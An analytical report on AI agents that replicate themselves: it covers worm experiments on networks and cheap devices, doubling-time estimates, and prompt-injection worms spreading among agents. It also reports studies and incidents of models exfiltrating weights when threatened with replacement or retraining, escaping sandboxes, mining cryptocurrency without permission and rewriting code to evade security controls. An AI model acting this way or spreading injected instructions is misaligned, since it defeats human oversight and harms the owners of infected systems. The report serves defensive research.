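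Air and colleagues describe their targets as easy. Each had one simple flaw and lacked a web traffic firewall, intrusion detection and any limit on repeated requests. Each also stored login details for the whole machine in a place that a compromised web application could read, which real sites rarely do. Air and colleagues expect, but did not test, that the main bottleneck outside a laboratory would be finding servers that current open models can both break into and run on.

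### A worm on a 33-machine network

The Toronto experiment did test whether a worm could find victims, but only within one network. For *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Jonas Guan and colleagues built an isolated mock company network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, workstations and small connected devices. Some ran Windows and others ran versions of Linux. In each of 15 runs, the researchers released a worm from one machine, gave it no information about the others and left it alone for seven days.

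On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses per run, gained administrator control of 23.1 of the 33 machines and installed itself on 20.4. The longest line of copies averaged 5.1 generations and reached 7 in some runs. The paper says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but 23.1 of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be the share of identified weaknesses that the worm exploited.

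How the worm installed itself depended on the machine's hardware. On a machine with a suitable graphics processor, it set up its own copy of the language model. On any other machine, it installed only the agent software, which sent its queries to an infected machine that had the model. At the start of each run, computers outside the network supplied the model, to represent earlier victims. A copy without a model doesn't meet the strict definition of self-replication, because it depends on another machine, but it can still find and attack new victims. A worm built like this needs some machines with powerful graphics processors but can spread through many that have none, so an estimate of how many machines are susceptible has to include both kinds.

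The worm also differed from Palisade's agents in having more trouble exploiting weaknesses than installing itself. It exploited 74% of the weaknesses it found and installed itself on 88% of the machines it controlled. The harness probably explains much of the difference. Palisade's agents had to work out the installation themselves, while the Toronto harness had purpose-built tools for it, and copies of the worm without a model had no large files to move.

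The Toronto team used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single graphics processor. Models of that size write faulty code, repeat attacks that have already failed and lose track of passwords. The harness compensates by splitting the work into phases, storing what the agent has learned, supplying guidance specific to the situation and making the agent drop an approach that isn't working. Copies also share the passwords they find and avoid attacking the same machine twice. The team argues that small models did badly in earlier tests mainly because they lacked information, and that their decision-making was already good enough. The results support this argument, at least on this network. A poor score with a general-purpose harness is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

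Even with this help, individual attacks often failed and the worm had to retry them. It went through 5.1 generations in a week, or at most about 33 hours per generation. This is much slower than Palisade's 54 minutes per hop, but the Palisade agents had a named target with a simple flaw.

The worm also read published advisories during the run and used them to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. Someone else had already found and described these flaws, so this isn't evidence that the worm can discover new ones. It still matters for defenders because an AI worm already inside a network could start exploiting a newly announced flaw with no further work by its author, whereas Witty's author had to write and release a new program to exploit one.

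Several times, the agent rewrote its own code after a failed attempt, in some cases to get around local security controls. Nobody had told it to improve itself. The team had placed the containment outside the virtual machines, where the agent could not alter it.

Guan and colleagues state two major limits of their experiment. Every machine had at least one exploitable weakness, whereas a real network would mix vulnerable machines with well-protected ones. No machine ran active defences, so the experiment did not test whether the worm could survive them. The experiment may also understate the danger, because the team deliberately left out features for hiding or resisting removal, which a criminal would have every reason to add. The team has withheld much of the design and restricted the code. Their university is setting up a process for vetted researchers to request access, but for now the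 work is hard for outsiders to repeat.

### Small models on cheap devices

Both of these experiments relied on data-centre graphics processors. In a post for Anthropic, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) looked at whether an AI agent could spread without such processors, across devices such as television boxes and smart ovens. They report three main results, each from a separate experiment.

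In the first, a 9B model got another model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, identifies the installer as Qwen3.5-9B and the installed model as Llama 3.1 8B. The hardware included a Mac, a PC with a consumer graphics card and a Jetson Nano, a small circuit board for running AI. The installer read the error messages on each device and wrote its own set-up scripts, whereas a conventional worm can run only on the kinds of machine its author prepared it for.

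Copies could also learn from earlier ones. When each generation passed its debugging notes to the next, the success rate for setting up a model rose from 45% to as high as 84%, according to 量子位. If nothing else changed, a rise to 84% would nearly double the reproduction number. The notes probably help most when the next device resembles the last one, as it often would among mass-produced devices.

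The second experiment ran a 26B model on 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each (Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). No box had enough memory for the whole model, so each held a few of its layers and passed its results to the next. The researchers did the setup themselves. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second. If one replication cycle needed 100,000 tokens (a round number for illustration), writing them at that speed would take about three days. Zhou and Freeman therefore expect such a replicator to be slow, with a doubling time of days.

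The design would also require 15 infected boxes for each new independent copy. The test boxes shared a local network, but boxes in different homes would have to exchange data over the internet, which would probably slow them further.

量子位 reports the post's calculation for Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected more than two million devices, many of them television boxes. In groups of 15, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies of the model. The article says these copies would together produce 80,000 tokens per second, roughly the output of 40 high-end graphics processors. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be about 52,000, so the higher figure must be based on a somewhat faster speed. On either figure, a botnet of that size would have less computing power than a modest data centre, but no single owner could switch it off.

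The third experiment came closest to a full replication cycle. Eight cloud machines imitated Android devices inside a firewalled network, and an agent driven by GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, tried to spread an 8B model across them. The agent reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that no other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle.

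Models of 30B or less could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that such models will match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate. Saxton's own experiment suggests how much the smallest models still lack. He gave a 1B model control of the lights in his house, with three rules and a list of three devices. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and didn't exist. He tested only one very small model for one evening, but models of about that size fit comfortably on a single cheap device.

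### The dispute over realism

Anthropic's post drew the sharpest criticism. Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiments contained no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that Anthropic had engineered the set-up to succeed. According to The Dispute Index, the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of *The Register* raised similar objections. In *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, Bonifacic (2026) considered the threat less novel than it seems.

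Kurtzer is right about the hacking. The imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent had nothing to break into. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and call the result an upper bound on success in the real world. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also reported that the tests were simplified and left out some security steps.

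Saxton is also right that the agent did not self-replicate in the strict sense. GLM-5.2 was too large for the devices, so it ran on a separate server throughout, and the model that spread was a different, much smaller one. Switching off that server would have stopped the agent. He quotes the paper's concession of the general point: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

The objection about agency has less force. The researchers did tell the model to spread, but so would anyone who released an AI worm.

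The other two studies fill some of the gaps in Anthropic's. Palisade's open-weight agents broke in and copied their own weights, and the Toronto worm found its own targets.

| | Palisade | Toronto | Anthropic (imitation devices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | prompt named it | worm searched the network | agent searched the network |
| Breaking in | one planted flaw per target | at least one planted weakness per machine | open port, no login |
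| What the agent copied | full model and harness | agent software, plus the model where hardware allowed | a smaller model than the one in charge |
| Active defences | none | none | simplified, some security steps removed |
| Main result | 0–81% of runs gave a working copy | 20.4 of 33 machines on average | all 8 machines in 4 of 5 trials |

Combining the best entry from each column into one imaginary worm would be a mistake, because the Toronto worm had a purpose-built harness, Palisade's best result came from a closed model that could not copy itself, and GLM-5.2 needed its own server. Still, when one team removed an obstacle for convenience, another team's agent overcame it at least some of the time. The exception is active defences, since none of the three experiments had an opponent who noticed the agent and responded. The results therefore help to estimate the infection rate b but give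 no information about the removal rate g.

### Whether models try to replicate unasked

Press coverage often conflates AI agents' ability to replicate with their inclination to do so. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, for instance, grouped the Palisade result with studies of models breaking free from their guardrails, although Palisade's agents were following instructions. Air and colleagues summarise the main experiments on inclination.

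Three of these produced attempts at replication or self-exfiltration, each under conditions that the researchers had arranged:

- Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models access to a cluster of machines and put them under operational pressure. More than half of the models tried to replicate.
- Meinke and colleagues (2024) told models that a replacement was coming. Some then tried to copy their weights to another server.
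- Greenblatt and colleagues (2024) trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It exfiltrated its weights in 35–80% of trials in which it had the chance, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

Zhang and colleagues' result is the most relevant to ordinary use, because companies do put agents in charge of clusters and under pressure. An agent may start another copy of itself to keep up with its work rather than to escape, but the extra copy could be a problem either way. In Greenblatt and colleagues' study, the low rate in the control condition suggests that the behaviour depended heavily on what the model had learned about its own future.

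By contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute reported no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its evaluations from 2023 to 2025, although the models' measured ability to replicate rose from 5% to 60% over that period. Air and colleagues conclude that current systems may not yet have any lasting motivation to replicate. They expect this to change as companies train agents for longer tasks, since an agent that stays running and controls more resources is more likely to finish. Experiments so far have neither confirmed nor refuted this theoretical prediction.

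Refusal rates are poor evidence of whether a model is inclined to replicate. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs against Palisade's first target, in none against the second and in 78% against the third. A model with a stable aversion to replicating would be unlikely to vary this much, and the wording of the prompts probably explains much of the difference.

### Outside the laboratory

By early December 2026, there was no publicly confirmed case of an AI agent copying its own model from machine to machine outside a controlled experiment. But agents have acted outside the limits of their tests. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked with Alibaba, in which an experimental agent got out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found and exploited real vulnerabilities and escaped a sandbox, but Air and colleagues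 note that it transferred no weights.

Anthropic has also disclosed four security incidents involving Claude, which it traced to hacking evaluations where the model had internet access. It announced three of them in July 2026 after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, it found the fourth in a group of transcripts that the first search had missed. That incident dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Gaining access to outside systems is not replication, but the fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months even though Anthropic had complete records of what its agent did. A defender facing someone else's agent would not have such records.

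## Estimating how fast an AI agent could spread

The replication experiments provide rough values for how long an AI agent takes to copy itself and how often it succeeds. With these values, the epidemic equations give doubling times of roughly two to ten hours on servers with powerful graphics processors, and a day or more on cheap household devices. The estimates do not account for defenders, and most also leave out the time an agent would need to find its next victim.

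### The parts of the generation time

For an AI agent, the time from one infection to the next has four parts:

generation time = search + attack + weight transfer + set-up

Search ends when the agent finds a machine it can reach and use, and attack ends when it controls that machine. Set-up means installing the software that runs the model, loading the weights and starting the new agent. Nobody has measured how long search takes on the open internet, and the times for attack and set-up vary with the target and the model.

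Transfer time is easier to estimate, because it is the file size divided by the connection speed. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits. Sending it takes about 7 minutes at 1 gigabit per second, a common speed in data centres, and 6 hours at 20 megabits per second, which is closer to the upload speed of many homes.

| Model file | 1 Gbit/s | 100 Mbit/s | 20 Mbit/s |
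|---|---|---|---|
| 27B at 4 bits (13.5 GB) | 2 minutes | 18 minutes | 1.5 hours |
| 27B at 16 bits (54 GB) | 7 minutes | 1.2 hours | 6 hours |
| Palisade's larger model (119 GB) | 16 minutes | 2.6 hours | 13 hours |

Storing each parameter in fewer bits shrinks the file but usually makes the model somewhat less capable. Palisade's larger model already used this compression, since its 122 billion parameters take up 119 gigabytes, or about 8 bits each.

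Each hop in Palisade's four-server chain took about 54 minutes, and Air and colleagues give 30 to 60 minutes as the usual range for a replication. If the 27B model in that chain was stored at 16 bits, the servers' connections must have averaged at least 133 megabits per second, because on a slower link, transferring the model would have taken longer than the whole hop. On a gigabit link, the transfer would have taken about an eighth of the hop, so a faster connection would have saved little time.

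An infected home computer can send an agent's weights to a new machine only as fast as its upload speed allows. If the new machine downloads the weights from a public site instead, the transfer is often several times faster, because home connections usually download faster than they upload. A limit on outgoing data from infected computers slows only the first method.

On very cheap devices, set-up takes far longer than transfer because the model writes its set-up scripts slowly. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that Qwen3.5-9B, running at the speed of television boxes, would need 28 to 51 hours to get a model running once. Sending a 9B model compressed to 4 bits per weight would take about half an hour, even at 20 megabits per second. Anthropic's researchers also let the small model consult a much stronger one, Claude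 Opus 4.8, but 量子位 reports that this didn't help because the small model couldn't identify useful questions.

### From hop time to doubling time

Suppose that each copy makes one attempt after another, that an attempt takes T hours, and that it ends in a working copy with probability p. Each copy then causes b = p/T infections per hour. If nobody removes infected machines, the doubling time is

T × ln 2/p

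With T = 54 minutes and p = 33%, this gives about 1.9 hours. With p = 6%, it gives about 10 hours.

The 54 minutes and the 33% both come from Qwen3.6-27B, though from separate experiments. The 6% comes from the larger Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 2 of 32 runs of a variant where the agents had to launch the next attack themselves. The ten-hour figure therefore combines one model's speed with another's success rate. It is still useful because the 33% counts a run as successful once the new model answers, whether or not a new agent goes on to attack. With only 32 runs, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%, which would put the doubling time between 3 hours and about a day and a half.

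The formula slightly overestimates the speed of spread when p is high, because it assumes new copies appear continuously. If all copies worked in step, their number would grow by a third every 54 minutes and double every 2.2 hours. The hop time is also uncertain, since it comes from three successful hops. Failed attempts may end sooner, or last longer, until a transfer times out.

The estimate could be too slow because it assumes that each copy attacks one machine at a time. A graphics processor can usually serve several conversations at once, so one copy could attack several machines at the same time. With ten simultaneous attacks and no loss of speed or success, the number of copies would multiply by 4.3 in each round and double every 26 minutes, about as fast as Code Red. In practice, the attacks would share one processor and the transfers would share one connection. Ten transfers of 54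 gigabytes would take 72 minutes on a gigabit link, compared with 7 minutes for one, which alone would raise the doubling time to nearly an hour. Each copy would also need ten suitable targets per round.

### Company networks and television boxes

The Toronto worm had to find its own targets, so its speed is a useful check. On average, it spread from one machine to about 21 in 168 hours. That is 4.4 doublings, or one every 38 hours.

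This average understates the early speed, because the network had only 33 machines and the worm had fewer left to infect as it spread. If all 33 were susceptible, an S-shaped curve with the same start and end points has the number of infected machines doubling every 29 hours at first. If the worm did most of its spreading in the first few days and then stalled on machines that were harder to infect, its early spread was even faster.

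Set-up on television boxes takes 28 to 51 hours. In Zhou and Freeman's experiment with debugging notes, later generations got a model running in 61 to 84% of attempts. If each attempt took as long as set-up on the boxes, the formula would give doubling times of 23 to 58 hours, which is consistent with the "doubling time of days" they describe. The real figure would probably be longer, because the calculation leaves out search, break-in and transfer, as well as the need to capture a whole group of boxes for each new copy of a larger model.

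| Case | Doubling time | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|
| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
| Code Red (2001) | 23 to 37 minutes | 4 to 6 hours |
| Mirai (2016) | 76 minutes | 13 hours |
| AI agent, 54-minute hops, 33% success | 1.9 hours | 19 hours |
| AI agent, 54-minute hops, 6% success | 10 hours | 4 days |
| Toronto worm, weekly average | 38 hours | 16 days |
| AI agent on television boxes | 23 to 58 hours | 10 to 24 days |

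The last column assumes that growth stays exponential, which the Toronto worm's small network would not have allowed.

Every AI estimate in the table is slower than Mirai, the slowest of the four measured worms. This gives defenders more time, but only if they notice the outbreak. If machines stay infected for L hours on average, R is pL/T, so the outbreak shrinks only when L is below T/p. At a 33% success rate, defenders would have to remove infected machines within 2.7 hours on average. At 6%, they would have 15 hours. If the agent spread at the Toronto worm's average rate, they would have about 55 hours.

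Companies usually take much longer than that. Air and colleagues cite the security firm Mandiant's median of ten days to detect an intrusion. If machines stayed infected for ten days on average, R would be about 88 at the 33% success rate, 16 at the 6% rate and 4 for the Toronto worm. Ten days may be too long for a worm, since the median includes intrusions by careful humans, and a worm that scans networks and moves tens of gigabytes should be easier to detect.

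### The ceiling for graphics-processor servers

Billions of devices are online, but the ceiling on independent copies is the much smaller number of susceptible machines that can run the model.

Air and colleagues note that only a small share of internet-facing servers have suitable graphics processors, but they give no count. If there were few such servers, an outbreak would be slower from the start because each copy would take longer to find a target. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 suitable servers were scattered at random among the 4.3 billion internet addresses, or one in every 430,000. A copy trying 357 addresses per second, Witty's average rate, would reach a target about every 20 minutes. At Code Red's six per second, it would take about 20 hours.

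Even after an agent finds a machine's address, it often cannot tell from outside what graphics processor the machine has. It may have to break in before it learns that the machine is too weak to run its model. If one in 50 vulnerable machines had the right hardware and each break-in took 20 minutes, the agent would spend about 17 hours on break-ins, on average, for each useful machine.

Powerful servers tend to sit together in data centres and university clusters, often with shared logins. A worm that reached one server could find the next few quickly but then struggle to reach another cluster. In that case, its early doubling time would be a poor guide to its later growth.

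The ceiling could also rise. Air and colleagues point out that both of the smaller Qwen3.6 models fall below 40 billion parameters, the research group Epoch AI's limit for models that fit on a high-end consumer graphics card. But they ran their experiments on data-centre processors with 80 gigabytes of memory. At 16 bits, the 27B model is too big for the RTX 5090, the 32-gigabyte consumer card Epoch AI had in mind, so it would have to be compressed to 8 bits or fewer. If it remained as capable after compression, many gaming PCs and workstations would become possible hosts, though many of them have slow uploads and their owners switch them off at night.

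### Devices that depend on another machine's model

When the Toronto worm infected a machine too weak to run its model, the new copy used a model running on another machine. Such weak machines increase the number of infections without adding any capacity to work out attacks.

An AI agent spreads more slowly when few of its victims can run its model. Suppose that each machine running the model can produce enough text for r successful takeovers per hour, however many copies of the agent share it, and that a fraction h of the victims can run the model themselves. The number of machines running the model then grows at a rate of rh per hour. With r = 2 and h = 5%, the rate is 0.1 per hour, so the number doubles about every 7 hours. If every victim could run the model, it would double about every 21 minutes.

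Once the shared processors are fully busy, infecting more weak devices only lengthens the queue. Those devices may still be useful to the worm because they can reach parts of a network that the machine running the model cannot.

*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* argues that removing any single machine would not stop the worm, because the models are spread over many infected machines. That depends on how many machines run a model. If only two machines in an office have graphics processors suitable for running one, disconnecting both would leave every other infected device there unable to plan an attack, unless it could still reach a model outside the office.

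### Cheap devices and a botnet the size of Kimwolf

The ceiling would be far higher if the model could run on household electronics. It would have to be small enough to run on groups of cheap devices, about 30 billion parameters according to 爱范儿, yet skilled enough to complete a replication cycle alone. No tested model met both conditions in October 2026. Zhou and Freeman forecast that one would by the end of the year, assuming small models kept gaining 13.7 points a year on the ECI, an index that combines many benchmarks. The ECI measures replication skill only indirectly, so the date could easily be too early or too late.

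The researchers estimate that a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million devices, could run 133,000 copies at 15 devices per copy. This estimate treats every device as a television box with 4 gigabytes of memory. According to 量子位, Kimwolf also included cheap routers, which usually have much less memory.

The division also assumes that all 15 boxes in each group are online at once. If each box is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 15 are online only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). The agent would have to keep spare boxes in each group, which would reduce the number of copies.

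Growing from one copy to 133,000 takes 17 doublings. At 23 to 58 hours each, that would take two to six weeks if no copies were removed, and longer once the time spent finding and breaking into new devices is included. A criminal who already controlled a botnet could skip this stage by installing the model directly on all its devices, which would quickly produce a large population of agents even if they were poor at spreading.

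The botnet's total computing power equals that of about 40 H100 graphics processors. Air and colleagues give a cloud price of $5 to $8 an hour for two H100s, so anyone could rent the same amount of computing power for $100 to $160 an hour.

### Growth through rented computers

An agent could also expand without breaking into anything, by renting servers with money it earns. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) describes this possibility and, according to Air and colleagues' summary, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat.

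Such a population grows only if each copy earns more than it costs. At the cloud prices that Air and colleagues quote, a copy of one of the smaller Qwen3.6 models costs $1 to $2 an hour to run, or $720 to $1,440 over 30 days. A copy of the 122B model costs $3,600 to $5,760. If copies reinvest everything they make,

doubling time = ln 2 × start-up cost of a copy/hourly profit of a copy

Suppose a copy of an agent costs $1.50 an hour to run and needs $36, one day's rent, to start. If each copy earns $2 an hour, it saves enough for another every 72 hours, and a large population that pools its savings doubles in about two days. At $1.60 an hour, doubling takes more than ten days. At $1.40, each copy runs out of money after 15 days, and the population dies out unless it has another source of funds. These earnings are invented, but they show that a small change in hourly income can determine whether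 the population grows or dies out. A worm on stolen machines doesn't need to cover these costs, since its victims pay for the hardware and electricity.

It isn't obvious where the profit would come from. Anyone can run the same open-weight model on the same rented processors, so competition should push the price of its legal work down towards the cost of running it. An escaped closed model might do better, because only its developer would otherwise be selling its work, but it would probably need more expensive hardware. Crime could pay more, but it creates victims who complain and payments that investigators can follow. Even if the crimes were hard to stop, providers could refuse to rent processors to the agent. Profits would also fall as more copies competed for the same customers or victims.

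METR has since studied agents that can use computing power without paying for it. For its first Frontier Risk Report, it examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents inside AI companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents work on their own without anyone at the company knowing or agreeing, and plausibly had a motive to. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or made one that would survive a high-priority effort to stop it.

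This assessment doesn't give a growth rate, but it suggests that an AI agent can now start replicating more easily than it can spread widely, at least inside a company that can search its own systems. A cloud provider would have less evidence for identifying a rogue customer, because many of its customers rent processors to run language models.

### The assumptions in Palisade's simulator

The highest estimate of speed comes from a public simulator built by Palisade. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*, the simulator chains together the replication times and success rates that Palisade measured, and assumes an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Claude Opus produced 13,000 replicas in twelve hours.

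That is 13.7 doublings, or one every 53 minutes. At Opus 4.6's success rate of 81%, the copies would multiply this fast if each attempt took 45 to 62 minutes, depending on whether they all make their attempts at the same time. Those times roughly match Palisade's measurements, so the arithmetic seems sound.

The main weakness of this estimate is that it apparently assumes every replica performs as well as Opus. In the experiment, Opus could not copy itself and instead installed Qwen3.5-122B, which succeeded in 19% of its own runs. A chain started by Opus would then continue at Qwen's rate. With the same timings and a 19% success rate, one agent becomes between 9 and 16 in twelve hours instead of 13,000. At 33%, the success rate of the best open-weight model, it becomes 50 to 100. Errors in the success rate compound with every generation, so a fourfold difference in that rate leads to a roughly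 thousandfold difference in the number of copies.

The simulation assumes unlimited targets, which makes little difference for the first few hours but soon becomes unrealistic. At the simulated rate, there would be about 170 million replicas after 24 hours. At two data-centre graphics processors each, they would need about 340 million, far more than exist, so the simulated growth could not continue for a full day.

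Palisade calls the result an upper limit and, as The Decoder reports, expects good defences to stop most real attempts immediately. The limit applies only to agents like the ones Palisade tested. A model that worked faster or attacked several machines at once could exceed it until it ran out of targets.

### Which inputs change the estimate most

Changing one input at a time shows where better measurements would help. The table starts from 54-minute hops and 33% success on a gigabit connection. It assumes the agent looks for a new target before each attempt.

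| Change | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.9 hours |
| Connection half as fast | 2.1 hours |
| 20 minutes of search per attempt | 2.6 hours |
| Success rate of 6% | 10 hours |
| Connection of 20 Mbit/s | 14 hours |
| 20 hours of search per attempt | 44 hours |

Connection speed makes little difference unless it is so low that the transfer takes longer than everything else. On television boxes, the model's speed matters more because set-up takes nearly all the time. If the model generated twice as many tokens per second there, the doubling time would fall by nearly half.

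Better models will raise the success rate, but going from 33% to 100% would make an outbreak grow at most about three times as fast, if each attempt still took the same amount of time. Search time could change the result much more, and it's the least certain input. Both search times in the table assume the same invented number of targets and differ only in scanning speed. Counting the reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable graphics processors would narrow the estimate more than another test against a target named in the prompt.

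## Instructions that spread from one AI agent to another

An outbreak can also spread among AI agents purely as text, through messages that each agent obeys and passes on. A "prompt injection" is an instruction planted in material that an agent reads. If the instruction gets the agent to pass it on, it spreads like a worm, except that it takes over agents that are already running instead of installing new ones.

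Instructions can spread between agents because a language model receives its settings, its owner's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and can't reliably tell which parts it should obey. Anything an agent reads can therefore change what it does next, whereas an ordinary program can usually read a file without this happening. This is why *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) treats reading as a threat to an agent's integrity.

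The generation time falls from hours to minutes. Every victim already has a model and a harness, so there is no need to transfer weights or set them up. The attack takes one exchange of messages, and an infected agent waits for another agent to turn up instead of searching for one. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) includes a trace in which an infected agent's message turned a second agent into a carrier in 55 seconds. A minute later, the second agent sent the instruction to a third. Each hop took about two minutes, compared with 54 minutes in Palisade's four-server chain.

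When agents rarely meet, most of the generation time is spent waiting for the next contact. An agent that hears from one new agent a day can infect at most one a day, however short the exchange. The shortage of graphics processors no longer limits the outbreak, because each victim supplies its own model, often by paying a company to run it.

### Early demonstrations

*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) presents Morris-II, a worm built for email assistants that look up old messages when they draft a reply. The assistant stores an infected email and later retrieves it, and the model copies the instruction in that email into the outgoing reply. The recipient's assistant then stores the reply. An earlier abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, lists sending spam and stealing personal data as uses for the worm. The worm spreads only when an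 assistant retrieves an infected email, so it depends on how the assistant searches its stored emails.

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, gave this kind of spread an equation. They simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs, with one agent in each pair asking and the other answering. The carrier was a doctored image, not text. An infected agent tended to pick that image from its album and send it to its partner, who saved it. If c is the share of agents carrying the image, then

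dc/dt = βc(1 − c)/2 − γc

Here β is the chance that an infected questioner infects its partner, and γ is the chance that a carrier recovers in a given round. β is divided by two because only half the agents ask questions in any round. This is the basic equation with b = β/2 and g = γ, so R is β/(2γ). The infection dies out if β is no more than 2γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/β. With β = 0.8, for example, at least 40% of carriers would have to recover each round for the infection to die out.

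The image spread from one infected agent to nearly all of the million in 27 to 31 rounds. A larger population would have offered little protection, because with β = 1 and no recovery, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million. All the agents ran the same model, LLaVA-1.5, so an image that worked on one was likely to work on the rest.

Agents recovered because their albums had limited space and new images pushed out old ones. A longer memory therefore made the infection last longer. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that satisfies their condition.

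### A worm for OpenClaw agents

Zhang and colleagues moved from simulated chats to software that people use. OpenClaw is an open-source program for running a personal agent with access to the command line, files and messaging apps, and it had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. At the start of each session, an OpenClaw agent loads a set of plain-text configuration files and treats them as authoritative. The worm gets the agent to write the instruction into one of those files, so the infection survives a restart.

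The researchers ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, using unmodified OpenClaw and five language models. They infected the first agent by hand and let the agents spread the worm from there. A trial counted as a success only if the new victim saved the worm's instruction, carried out its harmful part after a restart and passed it on. The worm succeeded in 63% of trials, with rates ranging from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for MiniMax-M2.5.

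The success rate depended about as much on the route of infection as on the model. Attacks succeeded 55% of the time through direct messages, 51% through web pages, and 82% through "skills", which are add-on packages that agents install from a public marketplace. Even Kimi-K2.5 accepted the infected skill in 53% of trials. Allowing infected agents up to three attempts on each target raised the success rate with DeepSeek-V3.2 from 54% to 78%.

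In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues let 90 chains run for up to five hops. The success rate per hop was 96% for skills, 86% for web pages and 74% for direct messages. If those rates held, about 82% of chains using skills would complete five hops, but only 22% of those using direct messages. Skills and web pages carry an exact copy of the instruction, but agents reword direct messages as they pass them on, which makes the wording less authoritative. These chains apparently used MiniMax-M2.5, the most compliant of the five models, so chains using the other models would probably break sooner.

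No agent removed the instruction by itself, and it was still in place after five restarts in all 90 cases the researchers followed. The worm therefore faced none of the natural recovery that slowed the image's spread in Gu and colleagues' simulation. An adapted version of the worm succeeded in 57% of trials on Hermes Agent, an independently written program, compared with 91% for the corresponding route on OpenClaw.

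### How much cleaning would end an outbreak

Zhang and colleagues used these success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 agents. They assumed that each infected agent meets k = 5 others per "interaction cycle" and infects each with probability p. They also assumed that operators clean a share γ of infected agents per cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected.

Without cleaning, the number of infected agents would grow by a factor of 1 + kp per cycle early on. To use this in a continuous equation, the researchers converted both figures into rates:

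b = ln(1 + kp) and g = −ln(1 − γ)

The share of infected agents then settles at 1 − g/b. With 5% cleaned per cycle, that is 95% to 97% of all agents, depending on the model. With half cleaned per cycle, it is still 37% to 58%.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that frequent cleaning cannot by itself prevent a widespread outbreak. But they tried only those two cleaning rates, and their own equations give a rate that would succeed. The outbreak ends when g is at least as large as b, which means

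γ ≥ kp/(1 + kp)

With Kimi-K2.5, kp is 2, so the infected population triples each cycle and operators have to clean two thirds of it to get back to where they started. The other models require more:

| Model | Success rate | Settles at, 5% cleaned | Settles at, half cleaned | Cleaning needed per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 84% | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 78% | 97% | 56% | 80% |
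| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3 | 56% | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 40% | 95% | 37% | 67% |

Whether operators could manage this depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the projection doesn't give in hours. At the required rates, an agent stays infected for an average of 0.6 to 0.9 cycles. If agents meet five others a day, operators have most of a day to find and clean each infected one. If they meet five others every ten minutes, only an automatic system could keep up.

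### Weak points in the projection

Zhang and colleagues use two different quantities as the reproduction number. One is kp, the number of infections an agent causes in a single cycle, which ranges from 2.0 to 4.2. The other is b/g, the R that determines whether an outbreak dies out, which ranges from 21 to 32 at a cleaning rate of 5% per cycle. An outbreak can persist even when kp is below 1. With one contact per cycle and the average success rate of 63%, kp is 0.63, but the same equations predict that about 90% of agents will be infected at 5% cleaning, because an agent stays infected for about 20 cycles, long enough to infect a dozen others.

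The figure of five contacts is assumed rather than measured, and the result is sensitive to it. At the average success rate, the cleaning needed per cycle is 39% with one contact, 76% with five and 86% with ten. The number of contacts also varies between real agents. An agent in a busy public channel may meet hundreds of others, while one that manages a single person's calendar meets almost none, so cleaning the busiest agents first should achieve more than the formula's estimate.

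The success rates could be too high or too low. They are based on up to three attempts of eight conversational turns each, which is a lot to fit into one contact. If each contact allowed only one attempt, the cleaning needed would fall to between 52% and 76%. But the rates also exclude agents that passed the instruction on without carrying out its harmful part. Kimi-K2.5 passed it on in 55% of trials, although only 40% counted as full successes. Counting the agents that only passed it on raises the cleaning needed to between 73% and 83%.

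Timing within the cycle matters even more. Under the formula, operators can clean agents that were infected earlier in the same cycle. If they could reach only the agents already infected when the cycle began, cleaning all of them would not stop the spread, because each would already have infected two to four others.

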